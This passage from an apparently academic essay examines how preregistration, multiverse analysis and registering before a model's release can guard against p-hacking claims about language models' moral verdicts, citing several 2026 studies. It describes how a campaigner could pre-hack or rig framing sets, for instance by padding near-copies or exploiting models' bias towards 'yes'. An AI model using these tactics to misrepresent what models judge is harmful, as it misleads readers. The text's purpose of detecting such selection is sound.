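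Single prompts have the same problem. In most of Oh and Demberg's scenarios, even the largest model gave one answer to some prompts and the opposite answer to others. A researcher who registered one of those prompts before seeing any answers would report one answer, perhaps with a very small standard error, and would not learn that another prompt gave the opposite. The verdict would still depend on an arbitrary choice of prompt, even though the researcher did not choose the prompt to get that verdict.

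Simonsohn and his co-authors replied that researchers can register every analysis they consider valid, run them all, and show what the conclusion depends on. For moral verdicts, this means registering a set of framings and reporting the verdict share for each.

Registering a set of framings also makes a private pilot less useful. If a campaigner has secretly found that two framings out of ten yield "permissible", registering all ten means also reporting the eight that don't. The campaigner could still fill the set with close variants of the two successful framings, so the strength of this safeguard depends largely on which framings count as asking the same question.

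### Several plans, and plans chosen to succeed

Registries commonly let researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to publish, so a researcher could file five plans, each with a different framing, run all five studies and make public only the plan with the most convenient result. That plan would still be detailed, dated before its data and faithfully followed. At the flip rate for changes of viewpoint, at least one of five independent framings would change the verdict 75% of the time, the same odds as in an open search through five prompts.

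Registries could prevent much of this by making every plan public after a fixed period, whether or not its authors had published. Journals could also ask authors to list all their registrations on the same question. Wu and Shi list two, with their registry numbers, and describe what happened to each. A reader can look up both, but can't rule out a third registered under someone else's name.

In 2021 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called preregistration a game changer but argued that, like random assignment, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science. A registration is not enough to show that a moral verdict is free of selection, because researchers can run private pilots or leave plans unpublished. It is also not always necessary. If a researcher ran a broad set of framings, published every reply and found the same verdict throughout, readers would have little reason to worry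 about the lack of a plan. A plan is more useful when verdicts vary, because readers need to know whether the researcher chose the framings before or after seeing the verdicts.

Maziarz argues that even ideal preregistration would not end the replication crisis, in which many published findings in psychology and other fields do not hold up when others repeat the study. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small details of design. Researchers who know their field can therefore register a design that is likely to give a publishable result, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". A drug company, for example, might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. It might also use a sugar pill as the placebo, because a placebo that mimicked the drug's side effects would make the benefit look smaller.

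People can pre-hack using published research instead of a private pilot. A campaigner who had read in Huang's paper that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to answer "no" with its reasoning switched off could register the question "Is assisted dying wrong?" and expect an answer that sounded permissive. The campaigner would be honest in the registration about everything except why they chose that wording.

Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes individual results more credible, but is mainly concerned about a field in which many teams register different designs and reach conflicting conclusions. For moral verdicts, such conflicts could show readers that the framing matters, but only if all the teams published and readers saw more than the one study a campaigner quotes. One alternative Maziarz suggests is multiverse analysis, which would put the different designs into a single study.

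### Three registered studies of model morality

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether a model's moral judgments vary more between languages when an act's morality depends on how well public institutions work. In one scenario, a driver pays a police officer to avoid a false charge. The work covered nine languages and six models. Powdthavee registered each of the two studies on the Open Science Framework, an independent website, before collecting the data. The plans fixed the hypotheses, the statistical tests and a measure of how much the countries' institutions differ. The results of the first study supported none of its predictions.

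Powdthavee's main prediction for the second study was that languages would differ more when the prompt left the state of the institutions unclear than when it described them as failing. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = .086). In a secondary comparison, also specified in advance, the unclear scenarios produced significantly more variation than dilemmas unrelated to institutions (p = .007).

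Powdthavee also registered a test of whether verdicts differed more between countries whose institutions differed more. The correlation was weak across all nine languages (r = 0.16, p = .206) and rose to 0.52 (p = .033) when Powdthavee left out Chinese after seeing the data. Powdthavee calls this step exploratory and says the result needs replication, but describes it more favourably in the abstract, as an association "with one theoretically informative exception". The plan is public, so readers can see that it did not include this exception.

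Powdthavee also lists eight deviations from the second plan, some of them trivial. One arose because the plan required flagging any group of answers with more than 20% refusals but didn't specify how to calculate an average when answers were missing. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o refused some of the institutional scenarios in Mandarin, so Powdthavee averaged over the models that had answered. Some of the Chinese averages therefore came from a different mix of models than the others.

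Powdthavee also cancelled a planned test under a rule in the plan. Three language models sorted the reasoning in the replies, and the rule required their agreement to reach 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.49, so Powdthavee dropped the test and reported the remaining analysis as exploratory.

Powdthavee also dropped a planned correction for running several tests, arguing that another statistical measure made it redundant, and states that this did not affect the conclusions. That claim is debatable, because only one of the three main hypotheses the correction was meant to cover gave a significant result, with p = .036. The simplest correction would triple this to .108, which is not significant. The planned method can be less strict, so the result might have stayed significant, but the list of deviations at least lets readers see the problem.

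Wu and Shi first registered a test of whether the model represents more malice internally than it expresses. They then changed how they anchored the scale, added texts for training the internal measure, and adopted parts of the statistical analysis after a first look at the results. The hypothesis still failed. Their second plan, dated 23 October 2026, covered four motives and fixed the sample, the exclusions and the result that would support each competing account. It also specified that conflicting results from the two deciding conditions would support neither account.

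The second study kept much closer to its plan, which had left open only the number of resamples used to calculate the confidence intervals. Wu and Shi also released digital fingerprints of the analysis code as it stood at registration, so readers can check whether code they obtain later is the same. But to show that the pattern extends beyond Gemma, the paper uses ratings collected from four Claude models on 20 and 21 October, before the plan was registered.

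Reblitz-Richardson asked whether models act against their own moral judgment under pressure. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can falsify waiting times to secure a bonus that pays for several jobs, including their own. The model chooses once as the administrator and once as an observer. The plan fixed the types of pressure, the main measure, the minimum number of usable scenarios, and three possible outcomes and how to interpret each. The main test used scenarios in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had a steady judgment and broke the rule in at least 15% of runs. In 19% of these scenarios, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the pressure was removed.

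The plan has 17 amendments, dated between 13 and 19 September 2026. Eleven came before there were any data from the model, and four came later but before the analysis they governed. The other two came after the relevant results, and for these the paper reports the outcome under both the old rule and the new one. Further experiments followed two more plans, which had 17 and 29 amendments.

Reblitz-Richardson amended the plan to add a second measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, after learning that the original measure was inconclusive under the strictest definition of the model's judgment. The 95% interval for the effect of pressure reaches down to zero on the original measure but stays above zero on the added one, so the clearer evidence for the main result comes from a measure that was not in the first plan. The paper keeps the original measure as the primary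 one and reports both.

A later change lowered the threshold for a check on the measurements of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The plan required 80% agreement between two ways of reading the model's choice, and two attempts gave 69% and 77%. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated that, for four of the five models, even a perfect measurement could not be expected to exceed 80%, and reduced the threshold for GPT-OSS-20B to 67%. The calculation is a good reason for a lower threshold, but it came after the failure, and the paper reports that the model failed the original threshold and passed the new one.

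Readers can follow these changes in detail and, because the models are open, rerun the experiments on the same versions. One weakness is that the plan is a file in the project's own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the dates of changes normally come from the author's computer. An author can alter those dates much more easily than the dates of a plan on an independent registry.

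## Committing to a model that has not been released

If a model was already available when researchers registered their plan, readers cannot rule out that they had tried the prompts on it first. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (June 2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose running the study on a model that comes out after the plan. Their protocol has three steps:

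1. Researchers settle the whole procedure on current models. They may try as many prompts, settings and sorting rules as they like, because none of these results will count.
2. They register the final procedure and the analysis, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible release, run the registered procedure on it, and report the result.

Researchers can still tune a prompt to today's models, but they can't test it on the unreleased model, and a prompt that sways one model may not sway the next. Waiting for a newer model without preregistering would not give the same protection, because researchers could start tuning again on release day. Four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered their test still gave a wrong result under at least one configuration they tried.

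### Which model comes next

A reader should be able to work out from the plan and the public record which model the rule selects. Suppose the rule is only "the next leading chatbot", and three candidates come out within a month. The researcher could run all three and then decide that the leading one was whichever gave the verdict they wanted. If a tuned prompt has a 27% chance of working on each new model, about the rate in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, it has a 61% chance of working on at least one of three.

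Their own rule was much tighter. It covered general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface. It excluded models labelled mini, lite, nano or small, and models for special purposes such as code or images. If several models came out together, only the one OpenRouter listed first counted.

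Even this rule left room for dispute about when a model counts as released. Thomas and colleagues registered on 25 March 2026 and took xAI's Grok 4.20 as the first eligible release. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* dates the model's release to 31 March. But xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list it as live on xAI's own service from 10 March, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported benchmark scores for the beta version by 12 March. Anyone could have tried prompts on some version of Grok 4.20 two weeks before the registration. There is no sign that Thomas and colleagues did, and the choice of model made little difference. Under a stricter rule the next model would have been Claude Opus 4.7, and by their published figures none of the seven hacks that worked just before the registration would have worked on it.

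The name can be ambiguous too. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* dates a revised version to 7 April, so "Grok 4.20" alone doesn't identify what someone tested. xAI describes the later Grok 4.7 as a model for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work, and readers could disagree about whether that makes it general-purpose. A safer rule would require researchers to register before any public access to the model, including previews, and to record the exact model identifier. This rule still wouldn't exclude the developer's employees or outside testers with early access.

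### The experiment

To tell a hack from a correct result, Thomas and colleagues needed questions with known answers. In one task, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other task, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days of one person's meals, and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in 50% of the pairs. If the model's answers put that share higher, a useless diet could seem to work.

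They used 11 configurations and 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. Six configurations presented one item at a time with different prompts. One prompt was plain, another included a few solved examples, and a third included a hint that polished or generic wording could be a sign of AI. Two more configurations kept the plain prompt and changed the sampling settings, and the last three presented ten items at once.

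A configuration counted as a hack if the model's figure reached a set threshold above the true value. Thomas and colleagues then checked whether the same configuration reached the threshold on the next model that gave usable answers.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0% written by AI | 50% with the later day lower |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
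| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Failed in the preregistered run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The preregistered run compared GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, with Grok 4.20. Six of seven hacks failed, but with so few cases the 95% interval for the underlying failure rate is roughly 49% to 97%.

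These figures are based on the assumption that a researcher is equally likely to register any of the hacks. A more calculating researcher might register the configuration with the highest figure on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed under both strategies. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company's models at a time, at least half of the hacks failed for every company, though some of those groups were very small.

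A researcher who registered on a random day during the period would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next model. The longest gap between releases was seven weeks, over the winter. Restricting the plan to one company lengthens the wait. For example, xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at intervals of 35 and 40 days between July and September 2026.

### How much was luck

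Some of these hacks would have disappeared without a new model. If each of 100 answers is a fair coin toss, the probability of at least 53 for the later day is

P(X ≥ 53) = Σₖ₌₅₃¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.31

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 100. Chance alone would therefore produce a "hack" 31% of the time, and 69% of such hacks would vanish on an independent rerun. The observed 72.7% is hardly different. A conventional test at the 5% level would need 59 out of 100, and only two of the 184 usable food-diary results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

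The 69% is only a rough benchmark, because every model was tested on the same 100 pairs. If exactly half of those pairs had the lower day second, a model that made no mistakes would give 50% every time. A model that misjudged each pair with 10% probability would reach 53% only about 20% of the time, so about 80% of its hacks would disappear on a rerun. Shared items can also make hacks last longer, because a diary with vague portions may bias one model after another in the same direction.

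Of the 184 usable food-diary results published, 44 (24%) reached the threshold. If successive models' results were unrelated, about 76% of hacks would fail on the next model, slightly more than did. For this task, the overall failure rate is therefore little evidence that changing the model stopped hacks that would still have worked on fresh answers from the old model. Rerunning each hack on the same model with new diaries would settle whether it did.

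An ordinary preregistered run already corrects for a lucky pilot. The next-model protocol is needed for framings that really move a model's answers, and the peer reviews are more informative about those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 0% of the reviews as AI-written in all eight configurations that presented one review at a time, and 11 to 13% in the three batched configurations, which presented ten at once. That difference is too large and regular to be luck, yet it disappeared with the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least in the one batched configuration that gave usable answers. But two of the three batched configurations had also worked on the two models before Sonnet 4.6. Over the whole task, a hack had a 26% chance of working on the next model, while only 12% of all results reached the threshold, so some hacks evidently persisted, though most did not.

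The food diaries contain a similar hint. Two configurations, the prompt with solved examples and the plain prompt with less random sampling, account for 10 of the 12 hacks that carried over. In the other nine configurations, only 2 of 29 hacks carried over. This pattern was found only by looking through the results afterwards, and several of the figures are exactly 53%, so it may not hold up. If it does, the average hides a few framings that work on many models, and a determined researcher would look for those.

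### Whether moral framings carry over

Other work also suggests that prompts often lose their effect when the model changes. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the best prompt templates don't transfer between models, even within one family. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model's responses. The correlation between the rankings for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 was −0.04, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The one sizeable correlation, 0.44, was between o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, which is a reason to include models from more than one company among those eligible for a plan.

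Huang provides the most useful evidence on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to answer "no", so the question "Is assisted dying wrong?" would suit a campaigner for assisted dying. The same question would have worked slightly against the campaigner on Claude Sonnet 5, which had the strongest tendency to answer "yes" of any model Huang tested.

A campaigner could make better use of a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or label expresses it. Huang found this preference in GPT-5.6-Luna and, in weaker form, in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Wording the question so that the wanted verdict was the affirmative one would help somewhat with all four. Changes to the story can also affect several models at once. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give examples of rewrites that flipped the verdicts of at least three of their four models, but they picked these examples for that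 reason, so the examples don't show how common such rewrites are.

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate for moral hacks as Thomas and colleagues did, because there is no agreed share of "permissible" verdicts to measure from. They could partly make up for this by checking whether a model's answers are coherent. If a framing makes a model answer "yes" in 70% of runs both to "do you approve?" and to "do you oppose?", the answers are inconsistent whatever the right verdict is, and researchers could test whether the next model shows the same inconsistency. This check would catch hacks that exploit words and positions, but miss a slanted story that moves both answers consistently.

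### One model or models in general

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the protocol would miss real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the later day had fewer calories in 55 to 95% of pairs, and found that the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat on the same model. That result is reassuring for researchers who use a model to measure something outside it, such as calories, which stay the same when the model changes. A model's moral verdicts, however, may change from one model to the next.

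In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three successive generations of four open model lines on a fixed set of trust benchmarks. Scores shifted between generations by much more than expected if nothing had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. If a verdict does not appear in the next model, the original verdict may have come from a tuned prompt, or the two models may really differ.

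How much it helps to commit to an unreleased model depends on the claim. Suppose a campaigner says that a particular model, A, considers assisted dying permissible. The campaigner has found one prompt on which A answers "permissible" in 80% of runs, while nine other prompts average 20%. Under the protocol, the campaigner registers the favourable prompt and runs it on the next eligible model, B, which answers "permissible" in 25% of 400 runs. This is a sound result about B under that prompt, but it doesn't test the claim about A. Anyone who reruns the prompt on A will still get about 80%. Even if B had also given 80%, readers would need A's answers to the other nine prompts to learn that A usually answers otherwise.

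The protocol can test a claim about one model if the researcher makes the claim before that model exists. A hospital that plans to adopt the next model from its supplier could register its questions and a prediction now, then put the questions to the model on release day. The claim and the test would then concern the same model, at least until the supplier changed or retired it.

Now suppose the campaigner claims that language models in general consider assisted dying permissible. B is then a fair test case, because the campaigner could not have chosen the prompt to suit it. The 25% share counts against the claim, and a share of 80% would have supported it, but only slightly. If the prompt yields mostly "permissible" verdicts in 80% of models, one favourable model is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as it would be if the prompt did so in half of them. Five favourable models in a row are (0.8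 / 0.5)⁵, or about 10, times as likely.

A plan for this kind of claim should therefore state in advance how many successive releases to test. Five would take about two and a half months at the pace of releases in the experiment. The factor of 10 also assumes that the models are independent, but two from the same company may share much of their training. The eligibility rule limits the claim too, because testing only large models from four American companies provides little evidence about the open models that many people run themselves.

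Even if several models gave favourable verdicts, the prompt might not be fair, since a slant that works on all of them would produce the same result. The campaigner could deal with the models' tendency to answer yes by registering two questions, one asking whether assisted dying is permissible and one asking whether it is impermissible, and counting a model as favourable only if it answers yes to the first and no to the second. A claim that models accept assisted dying more readily than some other act may be more likely to hold in the next release than a claim about assisted dying alone. Huang found that the models largely agreed on how to rank dilemmas by how much they favoured breaking a moral rule for the greater good, although Gemini 3 Flash was a consistent exception.

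## Which framings count as asking the same question

A campaigner who preregisters ten framings and reports the results for all ten can still bias the outcome by choosing which ten to register. The result is fair only if all ten are ways of asking the question the claim is about, and the campaigner has not left out other ways of asking it.

Framings can be equivalent for one claim and not for another. A prompt that describes one patient's pain in detail suits a claim about that patient, but not a claim about assisted dying in general. Researchers therefore have to state the claim before anyone can judge whether a set of framings asks the same question.

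### Three tests of a reasonable specification

Simonsohn and colleagues dealt with the same problem in statistics. They tell researchers to list every decision an analysis requires and the reasonable options for each, form all the combinations, and keep those that meet three criteria. Each analysis must be a sensible test of the hypothesis, given the theory behind it. Researchers must expect it to be statistically valid. It must also not be redundant with another analysis. For example, two analyses are redundant if they differ only in whether they add 1 or 1.1 to a variable before taking the logarithm.

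Each test has a counterpart for framings. The last column gives invented examples of framings that fail the counterpart tests when the claim is that a model considers assisted dying permissible.

| Test | Meaning for a framing | A framing that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible test of the question | The answer bears directly on the claim | "Would the hospital's lawyers approve?" |
| Valid | The model can understand the question and give any of the verdicts, and nothing pushes it towards one | "Is it permissible to honour a dying patient's last wish, as any decent doctor would?" |
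| Not redundant | It differs from the other framings in more than a trivial detail | The same prompt with an extra blank line |

Researchers should apply these tests before they see the verdicts, so that they can't drop a framing because they dislike the answer. They can still use answers to other questions. For example, they could require 95% correct answers on easy questions, such as Oh and Demberg's choice between killing people and sparing them, and drop any framing that falls short. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, accept validity checks even after data collection, if the checks don't involve the outcome under study. In their worked example on inflammation and depression, they judged a doubtful marker of inflammation by how well it agreed with other markers, not by how well it predicted depression.

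The redundancy test needs adjusting for language models. Adding 1.1 instead of 1 hardly changes a regression, but an extra space can change a model's reply. A researcher who discards all near-copies therefore also discards evidence of instability. One solution is to run a few near-copies, average their verdict shares, and count them as one framing.

### Two researchers, two circles

Simonsohn and colleagues picture all possible analyses as a large space. Each researcher draws a circle around the analyses they consider reasonable, then publishes a few of them. Two researchers who reach opposite conclusions may have drawn nearly the same circle but published different analyses from it, or they may disagree about which analyses are reasonable, so that their circles barely overlap.

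The campaigner and an opponent of assisted dying could disagree in either way. Suppose both accept the same 40 framings, of which 12 yield mostly "permissible". The campaigner publishes the result from one of the 12, and the opponent publishes the result from one of the other 28. If each had run all 40, they would have published the same result, which would have settled their dispute about the model.

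Suppose the campaigner accepts only prompts in which the patient is in severe pain and has asked repeatedly, while the opponent accepts only prompts that mention that relatives may be pressing the patient. "Permissible" might make up 90% of verdicts in the first set and 20% in the second. Both sides have disclosed everything, but they disagree about which facts belong in the question, and more runs won't settle that.

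Publishing whole sets can help even when the circles differ. Critics of a study that linked hurricanes with feminine names to higher death tolls objected to its choice of storms and its treatment of property damage. Simonsohn and colleagues showed that readers didn't need to take sides, because even if they accepted the original choices on both points, changing almost any of the remaining arbitrary choices made the effect non-significant. Similarly, if the opponent could show that "permissible" was rare even among the campaigner's own framings, the claim would fail by the campaigner's own standards.

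### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad divide the choices in an analysis into three types. In a type E choice, evidence or theory suggests that the options are equivalent, so picking one is arbitrary. In a type N choice, the options are not equivalent, because one is better justified or because they answer different questions. In a type U choice, researchers are uncertain whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. Only type E options belong together in one multiverse. Researchers can leave out the inferior type N options or analyse them separately. They should compare type U options side by side, as exploration.

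They describe three ways options can fail to be equivalent, and each has a parallel in prompts. One option may measure the same thing less well, as when an answer format produces replies that people can't sort reliably. It may measure a different thing, as when a prompt asks about the law instead of morality. Or it may give a less precise result, as when a format leaves few usable replies.

Mixing the types can hide a real result. If a study involves five choices with two options each, and one option is always better, only one of the 32 combinations uses the better option every time. Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated 300 people in whom each standard deviation of extra inflammation directly raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. When they combined every option they could think of, they got 1,216 analyses with a median effect of 0.01, so someone who trusted that median would have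 concluded that inflammation made no difference.

They then removed about 99% of the analyses for principled reasons and divided the rest into two sets of six. The estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.16 in one set, close to what the imperfect markers could be expected to show, and from −0.04 to 0.01 in the other. The sets were based on different assumptions about whether fatigue was a result of both inflammation and depression or a step on the way from one to the other. The data alone couldn't show which was right. Reporting the sets separately showed that the conclusion depended on this assumption.

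Classifying a change in framing depends partly on ethics. The change is type E if it should not alter the verdict under any serious moral view, type N if it plainly changes the question or the morally relevant facts, and type U if it is morally relevant under some serious views but not others.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made a similar division in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which a character could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. For each version of a dilemma, they averaged a model's 60 answers across three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, treating these differences as irrelevant. They then varied the context in ways known to affect people, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the hostages the reader's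 family.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, support for breaking the rule also rose, by 12 points with the family version, about 10 with vivid suffering and 8 with explicit benefits. The survey doesn't settle whether these changes to the scenarios are morally relevant, because irrelevant details can sway people too. A strict consequentialist would say that neither "terrified screams" nor a family tie should alter the verdict if the consequences stay the same, but many others would say that people owe more to their own family.

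Averaging over equivalent framings can hide differences between them. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% after averaging over the two option orders, the same as a model that is evenly divided under both. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each framing along with the average.

### Order, wording and viewpoint

Swapping the order of the options is the clearest type E change, because no moral theory makes permissibility depend on which answer comes first in a list. Running both orders equally often deals with the possible objection that readers take the first option as the default, or as the one the writer prefers. The labels should stay in their usual sequence, because listing (B) above (A) may confuse the model, as it seems to have done in Oh and Demberg's tests.

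"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are usually different questions. A person may be morally free to skip a friend's wedding and still have good reason to go. "Should I?" can also be a question about prudence. A model might advise a doctor against helping a patient die, because the doctor could go to prison, and still classify the act as permissible. For consequentialists who hold that only the act with the best outcome is permissible, what one may do and what one morally should do are the same, except in ties. Most other moral views separate the two, so replacing "Is it permissible?" with "Should I?" is a type N change when the claim is about permissibility. "Is it wrong?" belongs in the set, because on the usual definitions an act is permissible exactly when it isn't wrong.

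A strong argument supports treating a first-person story and its third-person retelling as the same question. Most moral theories hold that if an act is wrong for one person, it is wrong for anyone in the same circumstances, so "I" and "she" should receive the same verdict. This also applies to special duties, provided the retelling keeps the relationships. A mother has the same duty to her son whether she or someone else tells the story.

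The objection is that viewpoint also affects how far to trust the story. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from one of the parties, so a sensible judge might discount it, while a third-person account looks neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use viewpoint this way, as a cue about the social situation. Someone may also believe that a good adviser should speak more gently to the person involved than about them. First and third person are close to type E for an invented dilemma in which the prompt simply states the facts, but they are better treated as type U for a personal story from Reddit.

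### Hints and named criteria

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish edits that preserve a dilemma (surface edits and changes of viewpoint) from edits that add to it (hints of guilt or innocence). One hint was "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is evidence of a pattern and so bears on how much blame the narrator deserves. Another was that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted. Hints of this second kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, more than any other hint of guilt. Those people may know something the post leaves out, or their opinion may only add social pressure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their edits mix new evidence with rhetoric.

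The hardest hint to classify is "I feel like I messed up here". If the verdict concerns only what the narrator did, a later feeling is irrelevant. But a virtue ethicist, who judges character as well as acts, would say that remorse matters to blame. Most hints of guilt are type N and the rest, like this one, are type U, so none should be included in a set of supposedly equivalent framings.

That defence does not apply to a hint in the instructions rather than the story. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, one prompt described the second day of a food diary as a follow-up day on which healthier substitutions could mean fewer calories. This description fails the validity test because it gave the model no information about what the person had eaten and pushed it towards one answer.

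A system prompt that tells a model to answer as a utilitarian changes the question from whether an act is permissible to what utilitarianism implies about it. For a claim about the model's own judgment, naming a theory is therefore a type N change. Committed utilitarians might say that the two questions are the same because utilitarianism is true, but Kantians could say the same of Kant's theory, and the two groups would then include different prompts in the set.

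Naming criteria in the prompt is a milder intervention, and many researchers do it without thinking of it as a choice. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 307 dilemmas with four options each. Two options were the original opposing courses of action. The third was a compromise that kept an important aim of each, and the fourth reframed the conflict, for instance by adding a new principle or another affected party. Their standard prompt asked the model to weigh whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict.

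They suspected that the last two criteria favoured the compromise and reframed options, so they tried four other prompts on 12 models. The table shows how often the models chose either of those options.

| Criteria named in the prompt | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 46% | 53% |
| Ethics | 52% | 41% | 60% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% | 48% | 67% |
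| Conflict resolution | 60% | 59% | 69% |
| All three | 58% | 56% | 66% |

All 12 models chose these options more often when the prompt named either conflict resolution or all three criteria than when it named none. Naming ethics alone lowered the rate in five models and raised it in seven. It also moved several models' choices from compromise to reframing.

Any of these prompts is defensible. A mediator might say that resolving the conflict helps make an option morally good, while someone who believes in strict duties would say that a compromise with wrongdoing is still wrong. The prompt without criteria is the natural choice for a claim about how a model judges by default, but it leaves open what the model takes "most appropriate" to mean. To learn how much the criteria matter, researchers should run a separate set for each.

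### Translation and answer format

Describing an act in Hindi doesn't make it permissible, so a translation counts as the same question if it carries over everything relevant. But language can also suggest where events take place, and therefore which laws, customs and institutions apply. Powdthavee's driver, who pays a police officer to avoid a false charge, may face a different choice where the courts are honest. A moral relativist would say that the verdict itself depends on the community. Vocabulary is also a problem, because the nearest word for "permissible" in another language may suggest law or religion.

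In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Verdicts differed considerably between languages, although the translations, when checked, largely kept the original meaning. They also used a dataset of judgments that native speakers made in each language, which avoids translation. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

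The low Hindi score could mean that the models understand Hindi less well or apply values Hindi speakers don't share. In either case, a Hindi prompt measures something different from an English one or measures the same thing less accurately. Translation is therefore type U at best, and researchers should report each language separately. Otherwise, a campaigner could average six languages and use misunderstandings in one to offset clear answers in another.

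It is similarly hard to decide whether forced-choice and free-response versions of a dilemma count as the same question. The case for equivalence is that the facts stay the same and only the method of recording the verdict changes. People who think the right answer to many dilemmas is "neither" or "it depends" are the most likely to object, because a forced choice rules those answers out. Some evidence supports their objection. When Choi and colleagues offered people the compromise and reframed options as well as the original two, people chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. A model's choice between the original two may therefore be a poor guide to what it would recommend if it could propose something else.

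Allowing free answers can also change whom a model blames. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison, verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% with labels to 9% without instructions, though errors in sorting the free replies may account for part of the drop. Free answers are the valid format for a claim about the advice users get, and forced answers for a claim about which side a model takes when it has to choose, so a set that mixes the two formats is poor evidence for either claim.

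### How to rig the set

A campaigner can rig a set of framings by adding some or leaving some out. In the original set, two of the ten framings yield "permissible". Adding three near-copies of each of those two raises the count to eight of sixteen.

| Set | "Permissible" | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| With three near-copies of each favourable framing | 8 | 16 | 50% |
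| Without four of the unfavourable framings | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| With both changes | 8 | 12 | 67% |

A campaigner for assisted dying could pad the set of framings without repeating any wording, by asking whether it is "permissible", "acceptable", "justifiable" and "all right" but including only one question asking whether it is "wrong". Each wording is reasonable by itself. But some models favour the affirmative verdict, as Huang found, and that tendency would help the campaigner on four of the five questions. Pairing every question with its opposite would remove the imbalance.

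Another kind of padding leaves the share alone and makes the set look more thorough than it is. If the campaigner combines the ten framings with three greetings and four ways of separating the options, the result is 120 framings, still with about 20% "permissible". Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that sheer size can make a multiverse seem exhaustive when only a small part of it is informative. Suppose n framings all come from one family, such as questions containing the word "permissible", and that differences between families account for a fraction ρ of all the variation among framings. As a guide to the average over all families, the n framings are worth only

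n′ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

framings chosen independently. With n = 120 and ρ = 0.5, n′ is about 2.

Someone who wants to discredit a clear verdict can add poor framings to the set. If the model answers "permissible" in 90% of runs with ten sound framings and in 50% with ten confusing ones, the average drops to 70% and the model looks undecided.

Omissions are harder to spot than padding, because readers see only the framings that were included. Readers can write and run missing framings themselves, but only while the model is still available. A plan should therefore list the framings the researchers considered and rejected, with their reasons.

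### What a hand-picked set can establish

Thomas and colleagues reject this approach as a safeguard against p-hacking. They argue that researchers are free to choose which checks to run and report, so they can still report selectively. Showing that a result holds across a hand-picked set of checks doesn't limit how wrong it could be across all the analyses someone might have run. They add that such a set comes with no formal procedure that others could reproduce.

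They are right about the limit. If a researcher picks 20 framings and all of them yield "impermissible", we can't infer what proportion of other framings would yield "permissible", because the researcher may have picked the 20 for their agreement. Their own protocol has a related weakness, because they measured its success on 11 configurations they chose themselves, and they acknowledge that a researcher could search well beyond those.

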